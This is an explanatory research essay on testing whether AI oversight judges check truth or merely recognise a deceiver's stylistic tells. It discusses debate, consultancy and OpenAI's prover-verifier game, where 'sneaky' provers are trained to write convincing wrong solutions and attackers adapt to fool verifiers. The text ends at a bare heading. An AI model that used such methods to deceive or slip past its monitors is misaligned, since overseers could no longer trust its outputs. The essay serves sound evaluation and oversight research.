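# Testing whether an oversight judge tracks truth or recognises its opponent: held-out deceivers, style swaps and content edits

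## How a judge can be accurate without checking the truth

An oversight judge is a person or an AI model that decides whether another system's answer, or the argument for it, is correct. AI safety researchers study such judges because they expect AI systems to work on questions that people cannot easily answer themselves, and they want an alternative to just trusting the system. But a judge can become very accurate without ever checking whether an argument is right.

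Suppose a judge sees solutions to school maths problems from two models. The developers rewarded one model for correct answers and the other for wrong answers that look convincing. Nobody told either model how to write, but their styles diverged during training. The dishonest model now starts most of its sentences with "Note that", and the honest one starts most of its sentences with "So". The judge has to mark each solution right or wrong. It could check the arithmetic line by line, but looking at how the sentences start takes far less work and, with these two models, gives the right verdict nearly every time.

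The sentence openings are made up, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI in much this way, as described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their method is one of several oversight games, in which players who know more or reason better than the judge try to win its approval, and the designer hopes that being right is the easiest way to do so.

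*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than weigh everything there is to know about Bali. Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

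Consultancy is debate without the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one, and the judge must decide from the conversation whether to believe the adviser. The questions were about science fiction stories that the experts had read and the judge had not, and the experts could show the judge short verbatim quotes. Human judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies.

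A prover-verifier game also puts one speaker at a time in front of the judge. Kirchner and colleagues prompted a single language model, the prover, to play either a "helpful" role or a "sneaky" one. The prover earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. "Convincing" meant a high score from the verifier, usually a much smaller model, which reads a solution and estimates whether its answer is correct. The verifier is the judge in this game, and the sneaky prover is the deceiver, meaning a person or model that argues for a false answer.

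In the 2018 proposal, neither debater has to lie. Both may pick the same answer, and the hope was that both would end up telling the truth. In experiments, somebody assigns the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, because the experimenter has to know who is being honest to find out whether honesty wins. Irving and colleagues did this too in their own trial run. This is sensible, but it produces one set of mostly true arguments and one set of mostly false ones, written by debaters with different jobs. A judge that learns from these labelled sets can learn what makes an argument true, but it can also learn to recognise which debater wrote it.

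### Frozen and co-trained judges

How much a judge can learn about its opponents depends on when its training stops. A frozen judge does not change while its opponents train. The judge in Irving and colleagues' trial was an image classifier that guessed handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. They trained it on randomly picked pixels, then froze it while two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to it. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% on six random pixels and 88.9% on six pixels from a debate. Its training included no pixels chosen by a liar, so it cannot have learned a liar's habits. It still had weak spots, and the lying player, a search algorithm with full access to the judge, found them. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and passing off a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy.

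Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used off-the-shelf language models such as GPT-4-Turbo as judges and optimised the debaters instead. A debater would write, for example, 16 versions of an argument, and another model would pick the most persuasive. They then repeated the scoring with judges whose preferences had not been used in the selection. The judges still favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones, so Khan and colleagues had to impose strict word limits. Freezing a judge prevents it from learning its current opponents' habits, but doesn't remove the surface preferences it already had.

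A co-trained judge learns from the outputs of opponents that are training against it. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, trained a new verifier in every round on a mixture that included earlier provers' solutions, each marked correct or incorrect, and then trained the prover to convince that verifier. This closes loopholes, because each new verifier learns from the solutions that fooled the last one. But the same data give the verifier a large labelled sample of how its opponents write.

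Studies with human judges differ in the same way. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate and held regular sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit what they could learn during the study.

Irving and colleagues warned early on that training the judge and the debaters together (co-training) would be "particularly bad as a test of debate". Their reason was that co-training needs someone who already knows the right answers while the game is going on, not that the judge might learn to spot the liar. Debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the answers, so a good result with a co-trained judge would be poor evidence about those questions.

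The two worries have the same source. A judge can learn from its opponents that a style of writing goes with false claims only if someone has labelled which of their arguments are false. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the need for known answers as a limitation of their method, but suggest that training on problems with answers might carry over to fields without them. Whether it does must depend a good deal on what the verifier learned from the problems with answers.

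### Truth-tracking, opponent recognition and tells

A judge is *truth-tracking* if its verdict changes when the truth of the argument changes, regardless of who wrote the argument or how they wrote it. It relies on *opponent recognition* if it reaches its verdict by identifying the writer, or the writer's role, instead of checking the argument. This recognition depends on a *tell*, which is a feature that was associated with dishonesty in the judge's training data but doesn't make an argument true or false. For example, the phrase "note that" is a tell, but a wrong sum is not, because the judge should be looking for wrong sums.

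Timing can be a tell as well as wording. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they held back each pair of speeches until both were ready. Reward schemes may also create tells. Training went badly under one scheme that Kirchner and colleagues tried, and they suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles had quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier could easily tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

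Accuracy against the opponent from training cannot show whether a judge checks the truth or recognises who wrote the solution. Suppose the honest model is right 95% of the time and the deceiver is wrong 95% of the time. A judge that only identifies the author, and does so perfectly, scores 95%. So does a judge that checks all the arithmetic and makes a mistake on one solution in twenty. Testing on more solutions from the same two models only measures that accuracy more precisely. Using new problems doesn't help either, because the same models write the solutions, which still contain the features the judge uses to identify the author. This is easier to miss because testing on unseen problems is the usual safeguard in machine learning.

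A judge might also mix the two methods, checking easy solutions but judging hard ones, where oversight matters most, by their author. Other shortcuts are possible. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI judge's training data may have included their stories, so it could answer from memory without relying on the debate.

Kirchner and colleagues define a verifier as sound if it rejects the incorrect solutions of *any* prover from the same family of models, so a good score against a single sneaky prover meets only a small part of that definition. They also trained further provers to attack their verifiers, but they describe those attacks as far from complete.

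### Three tests

To separate truth-tracking from opponent recognition, an experimenter has to break the link between who is speaking and what is true.

One test uses a held-out deceiver, a model whose outputs were not used to train the judge. If the judge relied on the old deceiver's habits, it should do worse against a new one that lacks them. The result depends heavily on how different the new deceiver is, since a related model may well have the same habits. It also depends on how well the new deceiver lies, because subtler lies are harder to catch even for a judge that does check the truth. The hardest case is an adaptive deceiver, which is trained against the finished judge and so is rewarded for dropping any habit that gives it away.

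In a style swap, the experimenter rewrites honest arguments in the dishonest style and dishonest arguments in the honest style, without changing their content. This gives a matched condition, where style agrees with truth as it did in training, and a swapped condition, where that relationship is reversed. In the swapped condition, a judge that relies on style should start accepting lies and rejecting truths, while a judge that tracks truth should give the same verdicts as before.

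A content edit changes whether an argument is true but keeps its author and style the same, for instance by altering one number so that a correct solution becomes wrong. The verdict should then change, but a judge that has only recognised the author has no basis for changing it. Both content edits and style swaps can introduce rewriting error, meaning any unintended change made along with the intended one. If the altered sentence also reads a little oddly, the judge may be reacting to the oddness.

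### When the speaker is fair evidence

Recognising the speaker is arguably a fair way to judge a claim, though so far it has looked like a kind of cheating. People weigh testimony by its source all the time. If a salesman has lied in nine out of ten deals, it would be foolish to ignore his record in the eleventh.

Michael and colleagues' instructions allowed judges to rely on how debaters behaved. The original proposal had judges vote against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters also make mistakes, and told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They wrote that the judge's method is then "a function of their model of debater behavior and skill". This seems to have worked well with AI speakers. In feedback sessions, the judges collected signs that an AI was lying: few quotes, quotes that had little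 to do with the argument around them, and a tendency to let the truth slip when asked about the other answer. When GPT-4 acted as consultant and argued for the wrong answer, judges still picked the right one 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

Signs of dishonesty such as few and ill-fitting quotes help a judge only as long as the speaker stays the same and has no reason to hide them. According to the notes from those sessions, this sign works on AI systems "because they are bad at spin". A system that gets better at spin will stop showing it, and rewarding a system for winning judges over encourages that improvement. Dishonest human consultants, who were already better at spin, fooled the judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The comparison isn't clean, because a skilled liar also hides the evidence well, which hurts even a judge who checks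 everything. In about half of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Some evidence about a speaker is harder to fake than the way they start their sentences. A liar can easily change their wording but may be unable to find a genuine quote that supports a false answer. A judge who distrusts arguments with few quotes is partly recognising the speaker and partly noticing that the argument lacks support, which will still be worth noticing after the speaker becomes a better liar.

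Another option is to keep retraining the judge on its current opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest something close to this for future AI judges, with people continually supervising the judge as the debaters get stronger. This may well help, but each update requires someone else to supply reliable verdicts on the new debaters, which is close to the knowledge that Irving and colleagues wanted to do without. Between updates, the debaters also train against a judge that has only learned from their earlier versions.

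## A worked model of the three tests

It is hard to see how a real judge reaches its verdicts, so we start with an imaginary one whose habits we can choose, and calculate how it would score on each test. The numbers are made up for illustration, and no real judge is this simple.

In this model, half of the maths solutions from the earlier example are correct. Correct solutions mostly start their sentences with "So" and incorrect ones with "Note that". This tell agrees with the truth in a share *r* = 0.95 of solutions. On a share *w* of the solutions, the judge reads the mathematics and gets the verdict right with probability *a* = 0.80. On the rest it follows the tell, accepting "So" solutions and rejecting "Note that" solutions.

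### Matched and swapped accuracy

In the matched condition, the tell is as reliable as it was in training. After a style swap it points the wrong way just as often as it used to point the right way, so a judge that follows it is right only 5% of the time. This gives:

matched accuracy = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r*

swapped accuracy = *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)

gap between them = (1 − *w*)(2*r* − 1)

The model has three judges. Judge A reads every solution, judge B reads none, and judge C reads half. The table gives their accuracy in both conditions and against two new deceivers described later.

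| Judge | Share read (*w*) | Matched | Swapped | New deceiver, no tell | New deceiver, same tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.875 |

B is the worst of the three judges but the most accurate in training, so a developer who chose by training accuracy would pick it. Training that rewards accuracy would also push A towards B's method, because A's expected accuracy on a solution rises from 0.80 to 0.95 when it goes by the opening instead of reading the solution. This only happens when the tell is more reliable than the judge's reading. If A could check the mathematics with 99% accuracy, training would not push it to rely on the openings. So the problem should be worst on questions that the judge finds hard.

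Researchers have trained networks similar to A and B. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network has to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a network that read every digit correctly could be right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured the digits red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw the same images in grey scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. The paper also proposed a training method to make networks ignore the colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later found that this method can fail on very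 simple problems, but the contrast between the two networks doesn't depend on it.

Judge B also fails on the 5% of ordinary test solutions where the tell is wrong, but these are too few to noticeably lower its average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background.

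An experimenter can therefore look for reliance on a tell before rewriting anything. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a similar screening step. It picks out the training examples that contain the suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it, then tests whether the classifier predicts the label that usually goes with the cue more often than when the cue is missing. On solutions where the tell contradicts the correct label, judge A would be right 80% of the time, C 40% and B never. But a test set of 400 solutions has only about 20 of these, and they may be odd in other ways. A style swap can produce as many as the experimenter wants.

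### A deceiver the judge has never met

The held-out deceiver test replaces the old deceiver with one whose outputs were not used in training. Suppose the new deceiver starts its sentences the way the honest model does, so the openings no longer carry any information about the truth. The test works as intended in this case, because judge A still scores 0.80 while B drops to 0.50 and C to 0.65.

But suppose the new deceiver was trained from the same base model and picked up the same habit. B then scores 0.95 again, so it passes a test with a held-out deceiver without checking any sums. The score alone doesn't reveal this, so someone has to check separately whether the new deceiver writes differently. For example, they could train a simple classifier on the surface features of the old solutions and see whether it can pick out the new lies.

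A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too. Suppose a third deceiver has no tell and also makes subtler mistakes. Judge A still accepts 80% of the correct solutions but catches only half of the false ones, so *a* falls to 0.65, the same score C got against the deceiver without a tell. A's accuracy fell because the mistakes were harder to catch, even though it reads every solution, while C's fell because it lost a shortcut it had been using half the time. The size of the fall doesn't identify the cause either, because even subtler mistakes would lower A's accuracy further.

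A style swap does separate A from C. A scores 0.65 on the third deceiver's solutions in either style, so its gap is 0, while C's gap is 0.45. The judge's skill at reading, *a*, counts equally in both conditions, so it cancels out of the gap.

Research on image recognition ran into the same ambiguity. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Years of tuning could have fitted the models to the old test images, or the new images could have been slightly harder. Recht and colleagues argued that they could not tell which from a single model, so they compared many. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they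 had been tuned the most. The models with the best scores on the old images lost slightly less than the others, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to harder images.

An experimenter could use the same trick with judges by testing some that never trained on the old deceiver and so can't have learned its tell. If their accuracy falls just as much when the new deceiver replaces the old one, the new lies are probably just harder to catch.

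### Editing the content

A content edit produces a pair of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, with the same opening. If judge A's mistakes on the two are independent, it gets both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, so its verdict flips in the right direction. It gets both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so its verdict flips in the wrong direction. It gives both versions the same verdict on the remaining 32%. Judge B's verdict never flips, because the opening hasn't changed. If judge C reads either both versions of a solution or neither, its verdict flips correctly on 32% of pairs, wrongly on 2%, and not at all on 66%.

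So a judge that reads everything still fails to flip on about a third of pairs. A low flip rate in a real judge may only mean that the judge is bad at maths.

The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors when juries of language models vote on the same item. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries built from a single Qwen3 model, and around 0.7 for MiniMax models. Those figures are for repeated votes on one item, but two versions of a solution that differ in one number are nearly the same item.

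Judge A is 80% accurate on each version, so it could flip correctly on 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often it gets both versions wrong. If it never gets both wrong, it flips correctly on 60% of pairs and wrongly on none. If it gets both wrong whenever it gets one wrong, it flips correctly on 80% and wrongly on 20%. The difference between correct and wrong flips is 60 percentage points in either case, so it is a better summary than correct flips alone. The difference is 30 points for C and zero for B.

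The style swap gives the same three numbers. Adding matched and swapped accuracy and subtracting one gives 0.60 for A, 0.30 for C and 0 for B. Psychologists have used essentially this calculation since 1991, when Larry Jacoby introduced his process dissociation procedure. Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that Jacoby wanted to separate deliberate remembering from a mere feeling of familiarity. Jacoby compared a condition in which both lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to opposite answers. Lindsay and Jacoby later applied this to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word. The word "red" is a matched item in red ink and a swapped item in blue ink.

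Jacoby had to assume that the two processes work independently, which people still dispute. Curran and Hintzman found that the estimates for the two were correlated. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over items or people can create such correlations by itself. With judges of arguments, an experimenter can check the model without settling this dispute, by running both the style swap and the content edit on the same judge. If the two tests give clearly different numbers, at least one of the model's assumptions has failed.

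### When the rewriting changes the truth

The calculations so far assume that the rewriting worked. Suppose a language model does the style swap, and in 10% of solutions it accidentally changes whether the solution is correct, say by dropping a minus sign or fixing the mistake. The experimenter doesn't notice and keeps the old labels. Judge A is still right on 80% of these altered solutions, but the experimenter counts those verdicts as wrong, so A scores only 20% on them. A's measured swapped accuracy is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.

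The experimenter now sees a gap of 0.06 and would conclude that A follows the style on about 7% of solutions, when it never does. B's score stays at 0.05 because B doesn't read the solutions, so the damage can't affect it. This kind of rewriting error therefore penalises only judges that read the solutions. Content edits have a similar weakness. If 10% of edits leave a correct solution correct, A's rate of correct flips drops from 64% to 59%.

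Checking a sample of the rewritten solutions by hand would show how common such errors are. It wouldn't help if the judge is biased against the way rewritten text sounds. In that case, it is better to compare two rewritten versions than a rewritten version with an original.

A follow-up to the ImageNet study suggests that flaws in how people build a test can greatly affect its results. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones by how often human annotators agreed that an image fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured this agreement again and found that noise in the original measurements had biased the matching. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

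### False acceptances and false rejections

A judge can fail by accepting a false argument or by rejecting a true one. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these errors, though their consequences differ. When a system is in use, a false acceptance lets a lie through. If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, false acceptances reward lying and false rejections punish honesty.

Judge B's score against the deceiver without a tell shows why the two rates need separate reporting. B scored 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. A coin would accept half of the lies, but B accepts 95% of them, because nearly all now start with "So", and rejects only 5% of the correct solutions. The score alone can't distinguish a judge that accepts almost everything from one that guesses at random.

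Accuracy also depends on how many of the test items are false. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to check model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. Most of these checkers accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This weakness is hard to see from overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A checker with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time on that data. The same checker would be right only about 60% of the time on a set with equal numbers of true and false arguments, which most debate experiments use.

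Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study the use of such a judge to measure how often another system is right. A judge that accepts everything gives every system a score of 100%. Less extreme judges can overstate or understate a system's accuracy, depending on its true accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate accuracy for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and understate it for those above. Researchers can correct the score if they know both error rates, but not if they know only the judge's overall accuracy.

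Measuring both rates also prevents a verifier from looking safe simply by rejecting everything. Such a verifier would meet Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness, which concerns only whether a verifier rejects incorrect solutions.

Even separate rates don't always show the cause of a fall. Against the subtler liar, judge A accepts 50% of the lies and rejects 20% of the correct solutions. Against the deceiver without a tell, judge C accepts 57.5% and rejects 12.5%. In both cases only the false-acceptance rate differs from training, so distinguishing the two judges still requires a style swap.

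### How many items a test needs

Even a perfectly designed test gives a slightly different result with each new sample of items. For right-or-wrong verdicts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of independent items. At 80% accuracy, 400 items give a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.84. With 50 debates, the interval widens to about 0.69 to 0.91. Test sets of around 400 items are common when people have to check the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models as judges, used 400 trivia questions because people had to mark every answer by hand.

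A test with 400 items can easily distinguish A from C, whose swapped accuracies are 0.80 and 0.425, but it is much less able to detect a judge that follows the tell only occasionally. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many items an experimenter needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. The same kind of calculation shows that, with a separate set of 400 solutions in each condition, the smallest gap one could reliably detect is about 0.08, so a judge that ignores the mathematics on one solution in twelve could go unnoticed. To detect a gap of 0.02, the experimenter would need more than 6,000 solutions in each condition.

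Showing the judge the same solutions in both styles gives a more precise estimate of the gap, because the difficulty of each solution then affects both scores. Miller recommends this pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same formula applies to one judge in two conditions. If the judge's results in the two styles correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.028 to 0.02. If the judge always gives the same verdict in both styles, the gap is zero for every solution and its standard error is also zero.

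All these figures assume that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Four hundred solutions may be four solutions to each of 100 problems, and a judge that doesn't understand a problem will probably misjudge all four. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, which would raise 0.02 to 0.06. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. False acceptances can only happen on the false half of the items, so an experimenter with 400 items has only 200 from which to estimate their rate. If that rate is 20%, its standard error is 0.028 instead of 0.02.

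### Where real judges depart from the model

Some of the model's assumptions are similar to those Thakur and colleagues used to describe real judges. In their mixture, a judge applies the marking criteria with some probability and otherwise says "correct" at a fixed rate. Their judges tended to be lenient, whereas the judges in the worked model lean neither way. A lenient judge will flip less often after a content edit even if it ignores style.

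The assumption that *w* is the same for every solution is probably the least realistic. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that language models were more open to bias when the answers they compared were close in quality. A judge might read all the easy solutions with 95% accuracy and follow the tell on all the hard ones. If half are easy, it scores 0.95 in the matched condition and 0.50 in the swapped one. Its gap is 0.45, the same as C's, yet on hard solutions it is no better than B. An experimenter who only used easy problems would find no gap. For such a judge, subtler lies also widen the gap, because they make more solutions hard and the judge then follows the tell more often. It therefore makes sense to report the gap separately for easy and hard problems.

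The model also assumes that the judge either reads a solution or follows the tell, but a real judge may do both. It might check the mathematics, reach no clear verdict, and then decide based partly on a familiar opening. The gap would still measure how much the style matters, but it would no longer equal the share of solutions the judge didn't read.

There may also be several tells, and a rewrite may miss some of them. Suppose the tell still agrees with the truth half the time after the swap, when a full swap would reduce this to 5%. Judge C's gap is then 0.225, and the experimenter would think that it ignores the mathematics on a quarter of the solutions, when it actually does so on half. So a small gap is only reassuring if the rewriting reversed the style. Rewriting error makes the gap look too large, so the two effects could cancel out.

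Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to truth or style. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers. Unless a study randomises the order, some of its flips may come from the order alone. Human judges can also learn during the test. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, so a judge who started out trusting a tell could have given it up halfway through, and an average over the whole study would not accurately describe the judge's behaviour in either half.

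## Separately trained deceivers in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment

The closest published case of this problem with a real judge is the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI. They trained a judge alongside a deceiver, then trained new deceivers against the finished judge to see how long they took to fool it. They also measured how easily a small model could tell the deceiver's solutions from the honest ones, which is close to testing directly for features that identify the deceiver.

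### How the training worked

The problems were grade-school maths questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 ChatGPT-generated examples to a standard set, then randomly split the combined set in half, one half for training the prover and the other for the verifier. The two models trained on different problems, but the verifier still learned from solutions that the provers had written.

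In round 0, the verifier trained on solutions from the starting prover, which had no role yet. The prover then trained against that verifier, with a prompt assigning its role. The sneaky prompt set a "dishonest mode" and asked for a subtle flaw that would change the answer. In each later round, both models restarted from their initial weights, and the verifier trained on a mix of solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The amount of verifier training stayed constant, so any systematic difference between early and late verifiers comes from which provers' solutions they trained on.

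The verifier gives each solution a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. It is trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher.

In theory, a verifier that judges by style shouldn't last in this game. If it gives high scores to anything that begins with "So", the sneaky prover can increase its reward by beginning with "So" as well, and the next verifier needs a better criterion. Kirchner and colleagues, who adapted the game from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and others, proved an idealised version of this. They assumed that the verifier commits to its scores first, that the provers then respond as well as they can, and that provers can write any solution. Under those assumptions, the game is in equilibrium only when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts all its solutions and rejects every wrong one. However,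 real language models can't write every possible solution, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

### Two reward rules

How the developers reward the sneaky prover seems to strongly affect whether it ends up copying the helpful style. Kirchner and colleagues compared two reward rules. The "signed relative convincingness" reward (the relative rule) puts being convincing first, while the "correctness-gated convincingness" reward (the gated rule) puts playing the assigned role first.

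Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, and *V*′ that score minus the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let *s* be +1 if the solution fits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't. Then:

relative rule: reward = *s* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

gated rule: reward = *V* if *s* = +1, and −2 otherwise

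Kirchner and colleagues chose −2 because it was lower than almost all of the verifier's scores. The gated rule therefore almost always gives a higher reward to a solution that fits the role than to one that doesn't, even if the verifier scores it low. The relative rule gives −1 to any solution with a below-average score, whether or not it fits the role.

The difference matters most for a sneaky prover that is just starting to learn. Suppose it makes four attempts at a problem, with made-up scores that average zero:

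| Sneaky prover's attempt | Verifier's score | Relative rule | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Right, fairly convincing | 0.4 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, clumsy | −1.6 | −1 | −1.6 |

Under the gated rule, the clumsy wrong solution gets a higher reward than either correct solution, so the prover can increase its reward by first getting answers wrong and learning to make them convincing later. Under the relative rule, the clumsy wrong solution gets the lowest reward of the four. The prover gains from a wrong answer only if the verifier still scores the solution highly, and the surest way to achieve that is to write like the helpful prover.

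The training results fit this picture. With the gated rule, the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its verifier scores rose more slowly than under the relative rule. The verifiers also didn't improve steadily. From round 1 to round 3, the sneaky prover needed fewer and fewer training steps to match the helpful prover's scores, and the number didn't start to rise again until round 5. This is awkward for the theory, because the gated rule is the one that satisfies its assumptions. Kirchner and colleagues used the relative rule for their main results, but they had not tuned the gated rule as carefully and say it might have needed better settings or more rounds.

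### A small model that could spot the sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the gated rule had let the two roles settle into distinct styles. To investigate, they trained a very small language model as a discriminator to predict which role had written a solution. They used a small set with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions, and trained a separate discriminator for every 400 steps of the prover's training.

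They report the discriminator's performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the discriminator gives a randomly picked helpful solution a higher "helpful" score than a randomly picked sneaky one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the relative rule, the area came close to 1 by the end of the first round of prover training but stayed near 0.5 for the whole of the last round. Under the gated rule, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

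Kirchner and colleagues give the same explanation as in the worked model. After the first round, the correct solutions in the verifier's training data mostly come from the helpful role and the incorrect ones from the sneaky role, so the verifier will probably learn the roles' formats if these are easy to tell apart. They think solutions from provers that have already separated do little to make the verifier more robust, and they advise anyone who designs such a game to check whether it encourages early separation.

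Kirchner and colleagues' account is plausible, but the discriminator shows only that a tell was available, not that any verifier used it. They could have tested this by rewriting first-round solutions in the other role's style and checking whether the scores changed, but they report no such test. The failure of the gated rule is consistent with their account, but also with poor tuning.

The near-chance result in the last round may also understate how separable the roles were, because a tiny discriminator with little data can miss patterns that a larger verifier picks up. The last verifier could have learned the cue that made the roles easy to separate in the first round, since its training mixture still included solutions from that round, although the cue would have been of little use on the newer solutions.

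Giving the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each role would stop the role from predicting correctness. Kirchner and colleagues did balance right and wrong solutions when they sampled from earlier provers, but they report that correctness was still closely correlated with role. Balancing within each role would also require much more sampling late in a round, when the sneaky prover gets fewer than one problem in ten right.

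### New sneaky provers with their own weights

Over the rounds of the main experiment, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. This could mean that the verifiers were improving, or that learning to be helpful interfered with learning to deceive, since the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two prompts. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers that had their own weights and played only the sneaky role.

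These are adaptive deceivers, and there were three kinds:

| Attacker's reward | Reason for including it | When the attack counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rule | Removes the effect of shared weights | 95% of its solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones |
| Gated rule | Tests a reward that the verifier's training opponents had not used | Same as above |
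| Verifier's score alone | Tests whether simply chasing the score leads to wrong answers | Its accuracy falls below 20% |

They ran these attacks on verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training, and stopped an attack after 8,000 steps if it hadn't succeeded. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, as did larger ones. No attack succeeded after round 0 against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. The relative-rule and score-only attackers could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

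Judge B from the worked model would quickly have failed against attackers like these. It accepts anything that starts with "So", so an attacker that occasionally wrote "So" would get more reward each time and soon do it always. A verifier that withstands 8,000 steps against a model rewarded for fooling it probably isn't relying on a habit that the attacker can easily drop. This is better evidence than a good score against the old sneaky prover, and it is the strongest evidence in the paper that the verifiers learned something about correctness.

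A verifier could still rely on a tell and withstand these attackers. An attacker can only learn to drop a habit if it sometimes drops it by chance and is rewarded. The attackers came from the same family of models as the original sneaky prover. If models in that family nearly always show some small tell when a solution is wrong, 8,000 steps may be too few to find an exception. A deceiver from another developer might not have the tell.

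The rule for success also counts an attacker as a failure if its wrong solutions often get high scores but average slightly below the helpful prover's right ones. The number of steps to a successful attack therefore doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the verifier accepts, which anyone planning to use it would want to know.

For two of the attacks, the threshold for success also changes between rounds, because they compare the attacker with the helpful prover from the same round, which was itself trained to get high scores from that verifier. If later helpful provers are better at this, later attackers face a higher threshold, even if the verifier hasn't become any better at catching lies. The score-only attack avoids this problem because its criterion is just the attacker's accuracy, and it also took longer in later rounds.

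But the score-only attack can also mislead, because a judge that ignores the mathematics completely could look robust against it. Judge B gives a wrong solution the same score as a right one with the same opening, so training an attacker to raise that score doesn't push it to become less accurate. The attacker could start every sentence with "So" and solve problems as accurately as before, and the attack would count as a failure. The other two attacks avoid this problem because they specifically reward wrong answers, so it helps that Kirchner and colleagues ran all three.

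### Right and wrong solutions from the same author

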